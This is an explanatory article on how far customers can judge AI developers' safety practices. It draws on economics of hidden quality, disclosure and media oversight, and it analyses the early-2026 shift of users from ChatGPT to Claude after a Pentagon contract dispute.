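# Customer awareness of AI developers' safety efforts, and how safety disclosure can be made meaningful

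## What customers can and cannot see about AI safety

Customer awareness of AI safety is how much the people and organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) products know about the care developers take to prevent harm. Developers are the companies that train AI models and offer them to others, often as chatbots. Testing a model thoroughly costs money, and so does delaying a release to fix a fault. Customers mostly cannot tell which developers bear these costs, so they have little ability to reward the ones that do.

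A person choosing between two chatbots can compare their monthly prices, and after an afternoon with both she knows which replies faster and which writes better letters. She does not know how long each company tested its model before release, or what the testers were looking for. She will not see the safeguards, such as filters that stop the model from helping someone make a weapon, unless she triggers one. If one company delayed its model by two months to fix something dangerous, she sees only that the product came out later than its rival, which looks like a weakness.

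Some of the missing information is public, but a customer would have to find it and decide whether to believe it. *Behind the Feed* (2026), a paper on social media platforms, describes the small cues meant to tell users how an algorithm works. Many are in menus or behind links to other documents, and they give users little assurance about the quality of the information. Chatbots differ from social media feeds, but Singapore's information card for chatbots is a response to much the same problem of scattered information.

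### Practice, product and outcome

People use the word "safety" for several things, and one can be good while another is poor. Safety practice is what a developer does to make its systems safe, including testing, safeguards, staffing, and rules for delaying a release. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines responsible development to include practices such as testing during development, studying a system's likely social impact before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. Product safety is how likely the system itself is to fail, or to lend itself to misuse, under given conditions. A safety outcome is how often and how badly the product harms people in use.

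Good safety practices should make products safer, and safer products should cause fewer harms, but neither effect is reliable. Askell and colleagues point out that neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI, are hard to interpret, so even their developers have trouble predicting failures. They add that nobody can list every input a system might receive. A conscientious team can therefore test for months and still miss a serious fault.

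Popularity also makes it harder to judge a product's safety from reported harms. Suppose a careful company's chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, and a careless rival's harms ten in a million. If 100 million people use the careful company's chatbot and one million use the rival's, journalists can find 100 victims of the careful company and only 10 of the careless one. Dividing the number of victims by the number of users corrects for popularity if someone knows both numbers and the two groups use the products for similar things.

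Customers also cannot safely infer good practice from a lack of visible harm. A developer that runs a 5 per cent chance of disaster every year has about a 77 per cent chance of getting through five years without one. Harms may also go uncounted. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007, chapter "Targeted Transparency in the Information Age"), a book on policies that oblige organisations to publish information, describes how the public did not learn of medical mistakes and hospitals often did not tell even the patients and their families. A hospital with few known errors could therefore have been careful, or it could have not disclosed its errors. Chatbot conversations are mostly private, and a person who follows bad advice may never connect the result with the advice.

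Customers could still wait to see which products fail after release and avoid those. Askell and colleagues object that this leaves customers and the public exposed in the meantime, which matters most when a failure is catastrophic or irreversible.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists classify product qualities by when buyers can judge them. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) restated the distinction he introduced in 1970 between search qualities and experience qualities. A buyer can determine a search quality, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before buying it. Inspection isn't enough for an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. The buyer's main power over the tuna seller is that she can choose not to buy that brand again.

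*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product. *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) illustrates every kind of quality with a restaurant meal. The diner reads the price on the menu, learns the taste by eating, and leaves without knowing whether the ingredients were organic.

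Chatbots have a similar mix of qualities. The subscription price and the presence of a parental control are search qualities, but whether the control works is not. Speed and style are experience qualities, which people can judge in a free trial before paying. Accuracy is also an experience quality when the user can recognise a wrong answer, as a programmer can when the code fails to run. The same programmer may not know that an answer about drug doses was wrong, so for her the accuracy of medical answers is close to a credence quality.

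Resistance to misuse by other people is a credence quality for practically everyone, meaning that customers can't readily judge it even after long use. Someone could use a chatbot to plan holidays for ten years without learning whether it would help a stranger write a computer virus, or what testing the developer did before release.

Darby and Karni, as Lantzy and colleagues quote them, describe credence qualities as "expensive to judge even after purchase", which does not mean impossible to judge. A laboratory can test a tomato for pesticide residue, and a skilled team can spend weeks trying to break a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary customer will not pay for such tests, but an intermediary (a person or body that reads or gathers safety information on buyers' behalf, such as a journalist, a rater or an insurer) might pay for them once on behalf of many customers.

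Customer reviews are a poor guide to qualities that customers have no means of observing. Lantzy and colleagues analysed 158 Yelp reviews and found more unsupported claims in reviews of doctors and mechanics than in reviews of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. In a first experiment, readers also found claims about credence qualities, which customers cannot readily judge even after buying, less believable than claims about qualities they can judge from experience. These were early results from research still in progress.

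Sellers' own claims have a similar defect. Nelson's example is a stomach remedy advertised as the most soothing on the market. The maker would have an incentive to say so even if the remedy were the least soothing, so the claim carries no information. Nelson went on to argue that heavy advertising can still signal a good product, partly because brands that people buy repeatedly gain most from being remembered. That argument depends on buyers finding out what they bought, so it offers little reassurance about a chatbot's hidden safeguards.

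*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) examines markets for credence goods, in which an expert seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. In its model, the market can keep experts honest if, along with some other conditions, the customer can verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for an inadequate result. Asking a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car is an old way to verify the work. Nobody diagnoses the customer in a chatbot subscription, but the two protections carry over fairly well. Verification means checking the developer's practice, and liability applies to outcomes. However, an individual user has no replaced part to inspect, and to claim compensation she would first have to notice the harm and trace it to the product.

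### Why hidden quality is a problem for good sellers

Information asymmetry means that the seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer does. The best-known analysis, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), concerns used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. In the paper's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so it would seem that they should all be sold.

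If every car were for sale, the average quality would be 1, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5 for a car picked at random. But at that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars, those with a quality above 1.5, would keep them. The remaining cars have an average quality of 0.75, so a buyer would pay only up to 1.125 for one. At a price of 1.125, more owners withdraw, the average quality falls to about 0.56, and buyers will pay no more than about 0.84. At any price *p* up to 2, the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2 and are worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is always less than *p*, so no trade takes place at any price. Akerlof puts the loss at half a unit of value per car.

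Akerlof chose used cars as a concrete example, not a realistic one. AI products will not disappear from the market as good cars do in his example, because customers can judge much of what they are paying for, but the qualities they cannot judge are at risk. Akerlof observed that when buyers go by average quality, the returns from a good product go mainly to sellers as a group and only slightly to the seller who supplied it. The owner of a good car responds by keeping it, whereas an AI developer can stay in the market and spend less on testing.

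AI developers also differ from the used-car sellers in Akerlof's model, who know exactly what they are selling. A developer knows how many weeks it spent on testing and how many people did the work, but it may not know how safe the product is. Askell and colleagues warn that an overconfident developer will under-invest in reducing risk without meaning to cheat anyone. The information gap between developers and customers is therefore widest for safety practices. Developers usually know more than customers about the safety of the product itself, but perhaps not enough, and disclosure cannot give customers information that the developer lacks.

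Akerlof also listed institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Brands work partly because disappointed customers can retaliate by buying less in future. This is the repeat-purchase mechanism Nelson described, and it works only if customers notice that something was wrong.

### The chain of effects

Policies that require companies to disclose quality customers can't see for themselves have a mixed record. Fung and colleagues examined eighteen disclosure policies, in the United States and internationally, and concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive because the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who should use it.

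Their chapter on hospitals shows how disclosure is meant to work. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine wanted to halve medical mistakes within five years and recommended that hospitals publish errors that caused death or serious injury. Patients would then choose safer hospitals, and managers who stood to lose patients would have a reason to reduce errors. Fung and colleagues call this sort of sequence an "action cycle". Adapted to safety disclosure, it gives a chain of effects with five steps:

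1. Buyers notice the information.
2. Buyers understand it.
3. Buyers act on it, for instance by switching products or refusing to sign a contract.
4. Sellers respond by changing what they do.
5. Safety improves.

A disclosure can make products safer through customers' choices only if it succeeds at every one of these steps. The same five questions therefore apply to every case below, from hygiene grades in restaurant windows to scorecards for AI developers.

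Customers may not notice safety information. An older working paper from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reports that shoppers do little searching before they buy anything but the most expensive durable goods, and rarely consult unbiased third parties. The paper describes shopping in stores, and comparing products online takes less effort, so the finding may be weaker now. Customers can also see a label every day without knowing what it measures. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, another chapter of *Full Disclosure*, favours information about specific products in standardised formats that people can compare.

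Customers can act on safety information only if they have an alternative. Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance* summarises a later review by Fung and Kosack, which selected 16 experiments on transparency from a pool of 66 studies. Eleven of the 16 initiatives counted as successes, and success was more likely where people had competing options or where officials were willing to act. The experiments dealt with public services and development, so the success rate is weak evidence about chatbots. The finding about alternatives applies more readily, because a warning about one chatbot is of little use to an employee whose firm permits no other.

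The last two steps should be kept separate because sellers can respond in ways that do not help. The Transparency Policy Project lists firms' attempts to game the system among the main obstacles, along with people's cognitive limits and lack of real choice. For example, a developer could train a model to do well on a published test without changing how it behaves elsewhere, so its score would rise but users would be no safer.

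### Kinds of customer

Askell and colleagues count individuals, private companies and public institutions as consumers of AI. They expect these consumers to have limited information on average, though some will have more than others. They base this on an analogy with passengers, who cannot evaluate aviation software either, and not on a survey of what customers know.

Individual users often pay nothing for a chatbot, so they can't respond to learning that it is risky by offering less money, as buyers do in the textbook account. They can leave or decline to upgrade to a paid plan. They also have little reason to read about testing procedures, because one user's departure would cost the developer almost nothing.

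Firms and public bodies are in a stronger position than individual customers. A hospital or bank that buys access for thousands of staff can question the developer before signing, test the system on its own cases, and write conditions into the contract. It may also employ procurement officers whose job includes reading what sellers disclose. So a document that no individual would open might still complete the first three steps of the chain if a few large buyers read it. Whether they do is an empirical question, and depends on whether anyone in the organisation has the expertise to judge the developer's answers.

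Organisations also choose AI products for people who have no say in the choice. A bank's customers may talk to its support chatbot without knowing which company trained the underlying model. AI products can also harm or benefit people who are neither buyers nor sellers, an effect called an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, where bias is more likely to hurt the defendants than the institution that bought the software. Giving the buyer better information helps defendants only to the extent that the buyer takes harm to them into account.

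## How informed customers change a developer's incentives

A company that sells unsafe products can lose customers, face lawsuits from victims and incur fines from regulators. In a 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat these pressures (market forces, liability and regulation) as the usual reasons for a profit-seeking company to spend money on safety. They argue that all three may be weaker in AI than in other industries. Competition to release systems quickly can then reduce safety spending further, even if every developer would prefer a more careful industry.

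### Why the usual incentives may be weak

Market forces reward safety when customers pay less for risky products or avoid companies with a reputation for accidents. AI customers mostly lack the information to do either.

Liability can make up for some of this, since a court can examine a product after an accident far more closely than a shopper could beforehand. But someone has to bring the case, and Askell and colleagues note that it may be hard to hold any single company responsible for harms spread thinly over many people, such as a general loss of trust in what one reads online. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company or its insurer can pay, and people not yet born can't sue.

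A regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, but it needs to know how dangerous a system is, which is hard to measure even for the people who built it. If it guesses wrong, it will be too strict or too lenient. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can move between countries fairly easily, so governments may compete to attract them instead of making them more careful. When they wrote, hardly any law dealt specifically with AI. Governments have since passed several, so this part of the argument is more dated than the rest, although the danger is still difficult to measure.

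Safety work also takes time, and the delay may hurt a developer more than the expense of the work. The first company to offer a new kind of system can sign up users who then find it inconvenient to leave, and it can secure scarce hardware and researchers before its rivals do. If one developer cuts its testing to release sooner, its rivals can expect to finish further behind, so they have a reason to cut their testing too. If they all do this, the result is a race to the bottom on safety, in which they finish in much the same order as before but with riskier products.

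Such a race may not happen. Being first isn't always an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research. Drug companies do gain from being early, but they don't seem to compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They say that they are analysing a pessimistic case. They assume that AI companies care only about profit, though they doubt this is true, since the people who run and staff these companies have consciences.

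A small game captures the developer's choice. Let a developer earn *a* if it and its rival are both careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only the rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*, then being careful pays when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Customers who prefer safe products can shift this inequality towards care. They pay more for a careful developer's product, which raises *a* and *b*, and less for a careless developer's, which lowers *c* and *d*. They can do this only if they know which developers are careful.

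### Two developers and a safety programme

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each have 10 million subscribers who pay $100 a year, so each takes in $1 billion a year. Either can run a safety programme for $150 million a year, or $15 per subscriber. Prices stay fixed and nobody enters or leaves the market, so a developer can gain customers only from its rival.

Suppose A runs the programme and B doesn't. A share *i* of B's customers know this, and a share *s* of those who know switch to A because of it. A then gains $1,000 million × *i* × *s*. The programme pays for itself only if this gain is more than $150 million, which requires *i* × *s* to exceed 0.15, meaning that more than 15 per cent of B's customers switch.

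Suppose *s* is 30 per cent. If only 10 per cent of B's customers know about the programme, 3 per cent of B's customers switch, and A gains $30 million from a programme that costs $150 million. If 60 per cent know, 18 per cent switch, and A gains $180 million, which leaves it $30 million ahead. The programme and how much customers care about safety are the same in both cases. The table gives each developer's yearly revenue after paying for the programme, in millions of dollars.

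| Who runs the programme | 10% of customers know | 60% of customers know |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 1,000, B 1,000 | A 1,000, B 1,000 |
| Only A | A 880, B 970 | A 1,030, B 820 |
| Only B | A 970, B 880 | A 820, B 1,030 |
| Both | A 850, B 850 | A 850, B 850 |

When 10 per cent of customers know which developers run the safety programme, each developer earns more without it, whatever its rival does. When 60 per cent know, each earns more with it. A developer with the programme earns $1,030 million instead of $1,000 million if its rival has none, and $850 million instead of $820 million if its rival has one. Both therefore run the programme and earn $850 million each, which is $150 million less than if neither did.

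A price war has the same structure. Each company cuts its prices to protect itself, and they all end up poorer, but their customers benefit. Askell and colleagues cite price wars as a conflict between companies that is mostly good for consumers. In the two-developer example, people are better off overall if the programme prevents more than $15 of harm per subscriber each year.

The table also shows that developers together earn more when customers know little, so they might not be eager to inform the public. A also has to consider how quickly B would react. If B could copy the programme within a month, A would be ahead for only that month and would then earn 850, the same as B. Two developers who both foresaw this could each decide against a safety programme without ever discussing it. A would have more reason to start a programme that took B two years to copy.

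If the programme also delays A's releases, and 5 per cent of A's subscribers leave for B as a result, A loses another $50 million. The programme then has to bring in $200 million, and the threshold rises to 0.20. With 60 per cent of customers informed and 30 per cent of those willing to switch, *i* × *s* is still 0.18, so the programme that used to make A $30 million now loses it $20 million. At the same willingness to switch, more than two thirds of B's customers would have to know about the programme for it to pay, up from just over half.

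Informing customers only helps if some of them are willing to switch, because the share who are informed is multiplied by the share of those who would switch. If only 10 per cent of informed customers would change chatbots over safety, A could inform every one of B's customers and still fall short of 0.15. Estimating how many people will actually leave a chatbot over its developer's conduct requires evidence, such as the switching in early 2026.

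### Unravelling

The example leaves open how B's customers find out about the programme. The obvious way is for A to tell them, and two papers from 1981 suggest that sellers might voluntarily disclose much more than one might expect. Grossman argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that even a seller with a poor product would disclose its quality without a law requiring it. Milgrom reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them.

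Suppose developers come in five levels of safety, all equally common. Customers who knew a developer's level would pay $20 a year for the lowest, $40, $60 and $80 for the next three, and $100 for the highest. If every developer keeps quiet, customers pay the average, $60. Developers at the top two levels can get $80 and $100 by disclosing, so they do. Customers then realise that the silent developers are in the bottom three levels, so they offer $40. The $60 developers can now get more by disclosing, so they do too. That leaves two silent levels and an offer of $30, so the $40 developers also disclose. This process, called unravelling, leaves only the lowest level silent, and customers can infer from its silence that it is worth $20.

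The result holds even without competition. Grossman imagined a single seller of boxed apples who may label a box vaguely but not falsely. If the seller promises at least six apples, a rational customer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Milgrom called this attitude "extreme skepticism".

The result depends on strong assumptions. Sellers must be truthful, and disclosing and checking the facts must cost almost nothing. Customers must know that the seller has the information, agree about which products are better, and draw the right conclusion from silence. Nearly all of these assumptions are hard to meet in AI safety. A developer that doesn't know how safe its own model is has nothing precise to disclose, so customers can infer less from its silence. Checking a developer's claims is also expensive.

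Customers also don't know how much a developer has left out. Milgrom's basic model assumes that the buyer can detect when the seller is withholding something. He also examined a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and in that case the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a developer had 40 test results and a customer would read only three, the developer would report its best three. In Milgrom's model, the customer isn't fooled, because she assumes that the other 37 are no better than the worst of those three. But she can't tell whether the others are nearly as good or terrible, so the developer gains nothing from doing well on those tests.

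Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether people are as sceptical as the theory requires. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and adjusted how much they withheld based on those predictions. They seem to have withheld information because they expected receivers to be too trusting.

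In the five-level example, unravelling stops early if customers trust silent developers a little too much. If customers offer a silent developer $50, the $20 and $40 developers both do better by staying silent. These two are worth $30 on average, so customers overpay by $20, and two of the five levels stay hidden.

Chatbot users are probably less sceptical than the receivers in the experiment. The receivers knew there was something to disclose, whereas many users have never wondered what tests a developer runs. Users also get little feedback that might teach them to distrust silence, since safety is largely a credence quality. A column about the experiment, published on the economics site VoxEU, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A chatbot comparison could do this by printing "not disclosed" next to a developer's name, so that customers at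 least notice the gap. Arizona's voluntary grade cards for restaurants provide a test of the theory outside the laboratory.

### Can journalists do the work of a regulator?

Customers may learn about AI safety problems from journalists when developers don't disclose them. In May 2024, a new Google search feature that answered questions with AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The answer spread on social media, news outlets reported it, and Google adjusted the feature. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues start from this case and model mathematically whether media coverage could make developers choose safety without government help.

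In the model, users meet developers one at a time. Each developer makes a safe or an unsafe product, and each user adopts or refuses it. Users follow one of four rules: always adopt, never adopt, follow a good media outlet, or follow a bad one. The good outlet investigates developers and usually judges them correctly, but its users have to pay for the information. The bad outlet is free, but its advice is no better than a coin toss. Over time, users copy the rules of more successful users, and developers copy more successful developers.

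In the main version, a developer earns 0.4 (in arbitrary units) from each adoption and pays 0.1 to make its product safe. A user gains 0.4 by adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 by adopting an unsafe one. The good outlet costs 0.1 and is right 90 per cent of the time. These figures give the following average payoffs.

| User's rule | Safe product: user | Safe product: developer | Unsafe product: user | Unsafe product: developer |
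|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always adopt | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Follow the bad outlet | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Follow the good outlet | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.04 |

With a user who follows the good outlet, a safe developer earns 0.22 more than an unsafe one. With any other user, the unsafe developer earns 0.1 more, which is exactly what it saves by skipping the safety work. Safety is therefore more profitable overall when more than about 31 per cent of users follow the good outlet. As in the two-developer example, enough customers have to be both informed and ready to act.

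A developer's incentive to be safe depends heavily on how accurate the information is. If the good outlet were right only 70 per cent of the time, more than 62 per cent of users would have to follow it before developers gained from being safe. At 60 per cent accuracy, developers wouldn't gain even if everyone followed it, because the outlet would wrongly condemn too many safe developers and clear too many unsafe ones.

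With the payoffs in the table, paying for the good outlet is a user's best choice only when between about 41 and 82 per cent of developers are safe. If more are safe, she may as well adopt everything and save the cost of the information, and if fewer are, she does better to refuse AI altogether.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that users and developers go through cycles. When many users pay for good information, developers make safe products. Users then stop paying for information and adopt whatever is on offer, and unsafe developers exploit them. This makes good information worth paying for again, so the loss of safety is temporary.

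When strategies started out evenly mixed, safe development and adoption could reach high levels if the outlet was accurate enough and neither the cost of information to users nor the cost of safety to developers was too high. With the outlet right 90 per cent of the time, cooperation broke down when information cost users more than about 0.35 or safety cost developers more than about 0.25. The higher either cost was, the more accurate the outlet had to be.

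The outcome also depends on the starting mix of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes, and 38.6 per cent ended with every developer making unsafe products and every user refusing them. They also simulated smaller populations whose members occasionally tried a new strategy at random. These populations consistently reached high levels of cooperation, even when they started with no safe developers and no willing users.

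Correia da Fonseca and colleagues chose the model's payoffs rather than measuring them in a real market, so the percentages don't show how many chatbot users need to read the news. The model also leaves out biased outlets and users who follow several outlets that disagree. It is more useful for showing which conditions matter. Anyone could see that glue doesn't belong on a pizza, so journalists could report that failure accurately with little effort. A journalist who wants to know whether a developer tested its model properly for help with weapons has to investigate for much longer and is more likely to get the answer wrong.

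### Harm to strangers

Even a perfectly informed customer may pay only for her own safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. The driver has her own reasons to want good brakes. A pedestrian may have as much at stake but didn't choose the car, which makes pedestrian protection a difficult case for safety ratings aimed at car buyers. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues count only harm to users, so the success of media in their model doesn't cover harm to anyone else.

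The gap could be larger for chatbots. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a computer virus, the victims may never have used the chatbot. Suppose the $150 million safety programme would prevent $300 million of harm a year, $60 million of it to the developer's 10 million subscribers and $240 million to other people. Subscribers who understood this perfectly and cared only about themselves would pay up to $6 a year each for the programme. The programme costs $15 per subscriber, so the developer couldn't recover the cost from them, even though the programme prevents twice as much harm as it costs.

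Liability can close the gap without customers' help. A developer that had to pay for all $300 million of harm would spend $150 million to avoid it. But the victims would have to trace the virus to the chatbot and persuade a court to hold the developer responsible for a criminal's use of it. Regulation avoids this problem by requiring the safeguards. Askell and colleagues report that Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition for this sort of reason, since a company may not find it worthwhile to build safeguards against misuse if nobody can hold it liable and no rule requires them.

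Some customers also care about strangers. In the example, a subscriber would find the programme worth its $15 if she gave other people's losses three eighths as much weight as her own, since $60 million plus three eighths of $240 million is $150 million. That much concern seems possible. But she could also reason that her own subscription makes almost no difference to the strangers, and let other customers pay to protect them. A public body that buys for thousands of staff has less excuse for doing so, because its purchase is large enough to matter to the developer and it is supposed to consider the public.

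Informed customers are most likely to push developers to improve the kinds of safety that protect customers themselves, such as keeping their conversations private or not giving them dangerous medical advice. They put less pressure on developers to prevent misuse by other people, unless many of them care about the victims.

### Disasters that come without warning

Catastrophes are especially hard for customers to guard against, because two developers with very different risks of causing one may have identical records. Askell and colleagues also suggest that if AI progress came in a sudden leap, the company that made it might gain so large an advantage over its rivals that customers' reactions would hardly affect its plans.

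Liability is also a poor answer here. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. If a $150 million programme would remove the risk, a developer that cared only about profit would turn it down.

Regulation can require the programme before anything goes wrong, and Askell and colleagues think such advance measures may work better than liability or customers' reactions if progress is sudden. Customers also have some influence beforehand, because they can ask about a developer's safety practices. A developer can say how long it tested a model, who did the testing and what result would have stopped the release. Smaller failures can serve as warnings if the developer reports them and they have something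 in common with the large ones. Customers can't learn from this how likely a catastrophe is, but they may learn which developers are checking for the risk of one.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

Like the maker of Nelson's stomach remedy, a careless developer has a reason to praise its own product. Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is free to make and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Grossman's example is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." Nobody can check this, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. But a seller can guarantee a diamond's weight in writing, and the buyer can return it if an independent party finds that it weighs less.

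When a developer says only that it takes safety seriously, customers will find the claim hard to check. If it says that an outside team spent six weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before release, the team can confirm it. Specific claims are easier to verify, and they also give a court or regulator grounds to punish the developer if they turn out to be false.

Grossman had another remedy for qualities that are too expensive to check, such as how well a car is built. Anyone can see that a car has broken down, so the maker can offer a warranty against breakdowns. The warranty costs the maker of a good car less because fewer of its cars will need repairs. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate business customers if its system leaked their data. Like liability, a warranty covers only harms that customers can detect and trace. Grossman's model also assumes that the chance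 of failure depends only on quality, and warranties work less well when it depends on how the customer uses the product.

Askell and colleagues suggest several ways for developers to let outsiders check their work, including laboratory visits and rewards for finding faults. They don't recommend complete openness, because some details would help people misuse the system and others are private. A customer may therefore have to trust an independent auditor who has seen more than she can. Audits may also make customers more willing to act on what they hear. If an audit added $20 million a year to the cost of A's programme, A would recover it by persuading another 2 per cent of B's customers to switch.

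## The move from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026

In late February 2026, a dispute over military uses of AI led many Americans to delete OpenAI's ChatGPT and install Claude, made by its rival Anthropic. Chatbot users rarely have such a clear reason to switch products over a developer's behavior. Market researchers tracked users' behavior daily, and their data give some idea of how many customers will act on what they learn about a developer.

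### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Until shortly before the dispute, it was the only leading developer whose AI was approved for use in classified military systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. But it did not allow the military to use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to drop either limit. He argued that even the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

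On Friday 27 February, the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI announced almost immediately that it would take Anthropic's place, in a deal that Fortune (2026) valued at up to $200 million. Angry users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and some recommended Claude instead.

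On Monday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company shouldn't have rushed out the deal, which he said "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI then amended the contract. According to BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's published terms rule out using its tools to watch US citizens through personal information bought from companies, as well as any use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA.

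BGR reported that more than 2.5 million people were getting rid of ChatGPT, but didn't explain what this figure counted. A boycott campaign can count everyone who signs a pledge or shares a post, so the figure is not good evidence that 2.5 million people closed their accounts. Even if they had, ChatGPT would have lost about one in 400 of its roughly one billion monthly users.

### The first few days

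The most detailed figures come from Sensor Tower, a market research company that estimates app downloads, use and deletions. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent from Friday to Saturday 28 February, to almost four times Friday's number.

The 295 per cent figure is the rise in app deletions compared with an ordinary day, not the share of users who left. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295 per cent rise takes that to about four in 1,000. Lee gave no figure for an ordinary day, so readers can't work out from the percentage how many people deleted the app. Some of them may have kept using ChatGPT on the website, because deleting the app doesn't close an account.

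The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily users in the US fell 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday, but people probably use chatbots less every weekend, when fewer of them are working. ChatGPT had only 2 per cent fewer daily users than in the previous week. Lee also reported that visits to its US website were down 17 per cent, but this seems to compare Sunday 1 March with Monday 23 February, so the weekend may again explain part of the fall.

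Claude's US downloads slightly more than doubled in two days, rising 37 per cent on Friday and a further 51 per cent on Saturday. Lee dates OpenAI's announcement to Saturday. If that is right, Friday's rise came before it, and some people were rewarding Anthropic's refusal rather than punishing OpenAI. ChatGPT's own downloads rose 14 per cent on Friday and fell 13 per cent on Saturday.

On Monday 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Downloads count only new installations, so a newer app can lead on downloads while having far fewer users. Some of the new users also paid. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28 per cent on Friday and 25 per cent on Saturday, or 60 per cent over the two days.

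Claude's growth looks dramatic partly because it started so small. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude's daily users in the US grew by about 27 per cent in the three days from 27 February to 1 March, but at that ratio the extra users would equal less than half a per cent of ChatGPT's audience. The ratio appears to be worldwide, so the share in the US may have been higher.

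A small developer can therefore gain a lot when only a small share of a larger rival's customers switch to it. In the earlier example of two equal developers, a safety programme that cost 15 per cent of revenue had to attract 15 per cent of the rival's customers. If the rival had 60 times as many customers, 0.25 per cent would be enough.

### Whether the shift lasted

People kept deleting ChatGPT at an unusually high rate for at least two weeks. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), which also uses Sensor Tower's data, puts the peak in the week of 9 to 15 March, when US uninstalls were about 200 per cent above average. This was a week after Altman's admission, so his attempt to repair the damage didn't immediately return uninstalls to normal. Claude led in daily downloads only from 1 to 5 March (Huang's dates start a day earlier than Lee's). ChatGPT led every day from then until Huang wrote in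 June, though by much less than before.

Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's worldwide estimates for the months before and after the dispute, counting both apps and websites.

| | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's monthly users | 1.05 billion | 1.11 billion |
| Claude's monthly users | 60 million | 245 million |
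| ChatGPT's market share | 52.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude's market share | 3% | 10.3% |

ChatGPT lost market share even though it gained 60 million users. Someone who uses both chatbots counts once for each, so ChatGPT's share falls when its users also try Claude, even if none of them leave.

Many people seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. Americans who installed Claude in early 2026 used ChatGPT only about 5 per cent less in the following month, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Become Fastest App To Reach 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026). A few of them may have stopped using it completely, or many may have used it slightly less. A developer that charges by subscription loses no subscription revenue when a customer adds a rival's product but keeps paying for the old one.

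ChatGPT's share had also been falling long before the dispute. From 65.3 per cent in December 2024, it fell by about one percentage point a month during 2025 and by 1.3 points a month over the next five months. Claude's share was already rising quickly. It grew by about 70 per cent in the two months up to February and by about 96 per cent in the next two. Mint's *AI app market shift* (2026) reports that it was 5.1 per cent in February and 10 per cent in April. The dispute may have sped up Claude's growth, but Claude would probably have grown a lot without it.

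In September, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website had risen from 25 to 45 per cent. Mint, using a different measure of retention, reported 73.7 per cent for Claude and 86 per cent for ChatGPT. None of these figures separate people who came because of the Pentagon dispute from other users.

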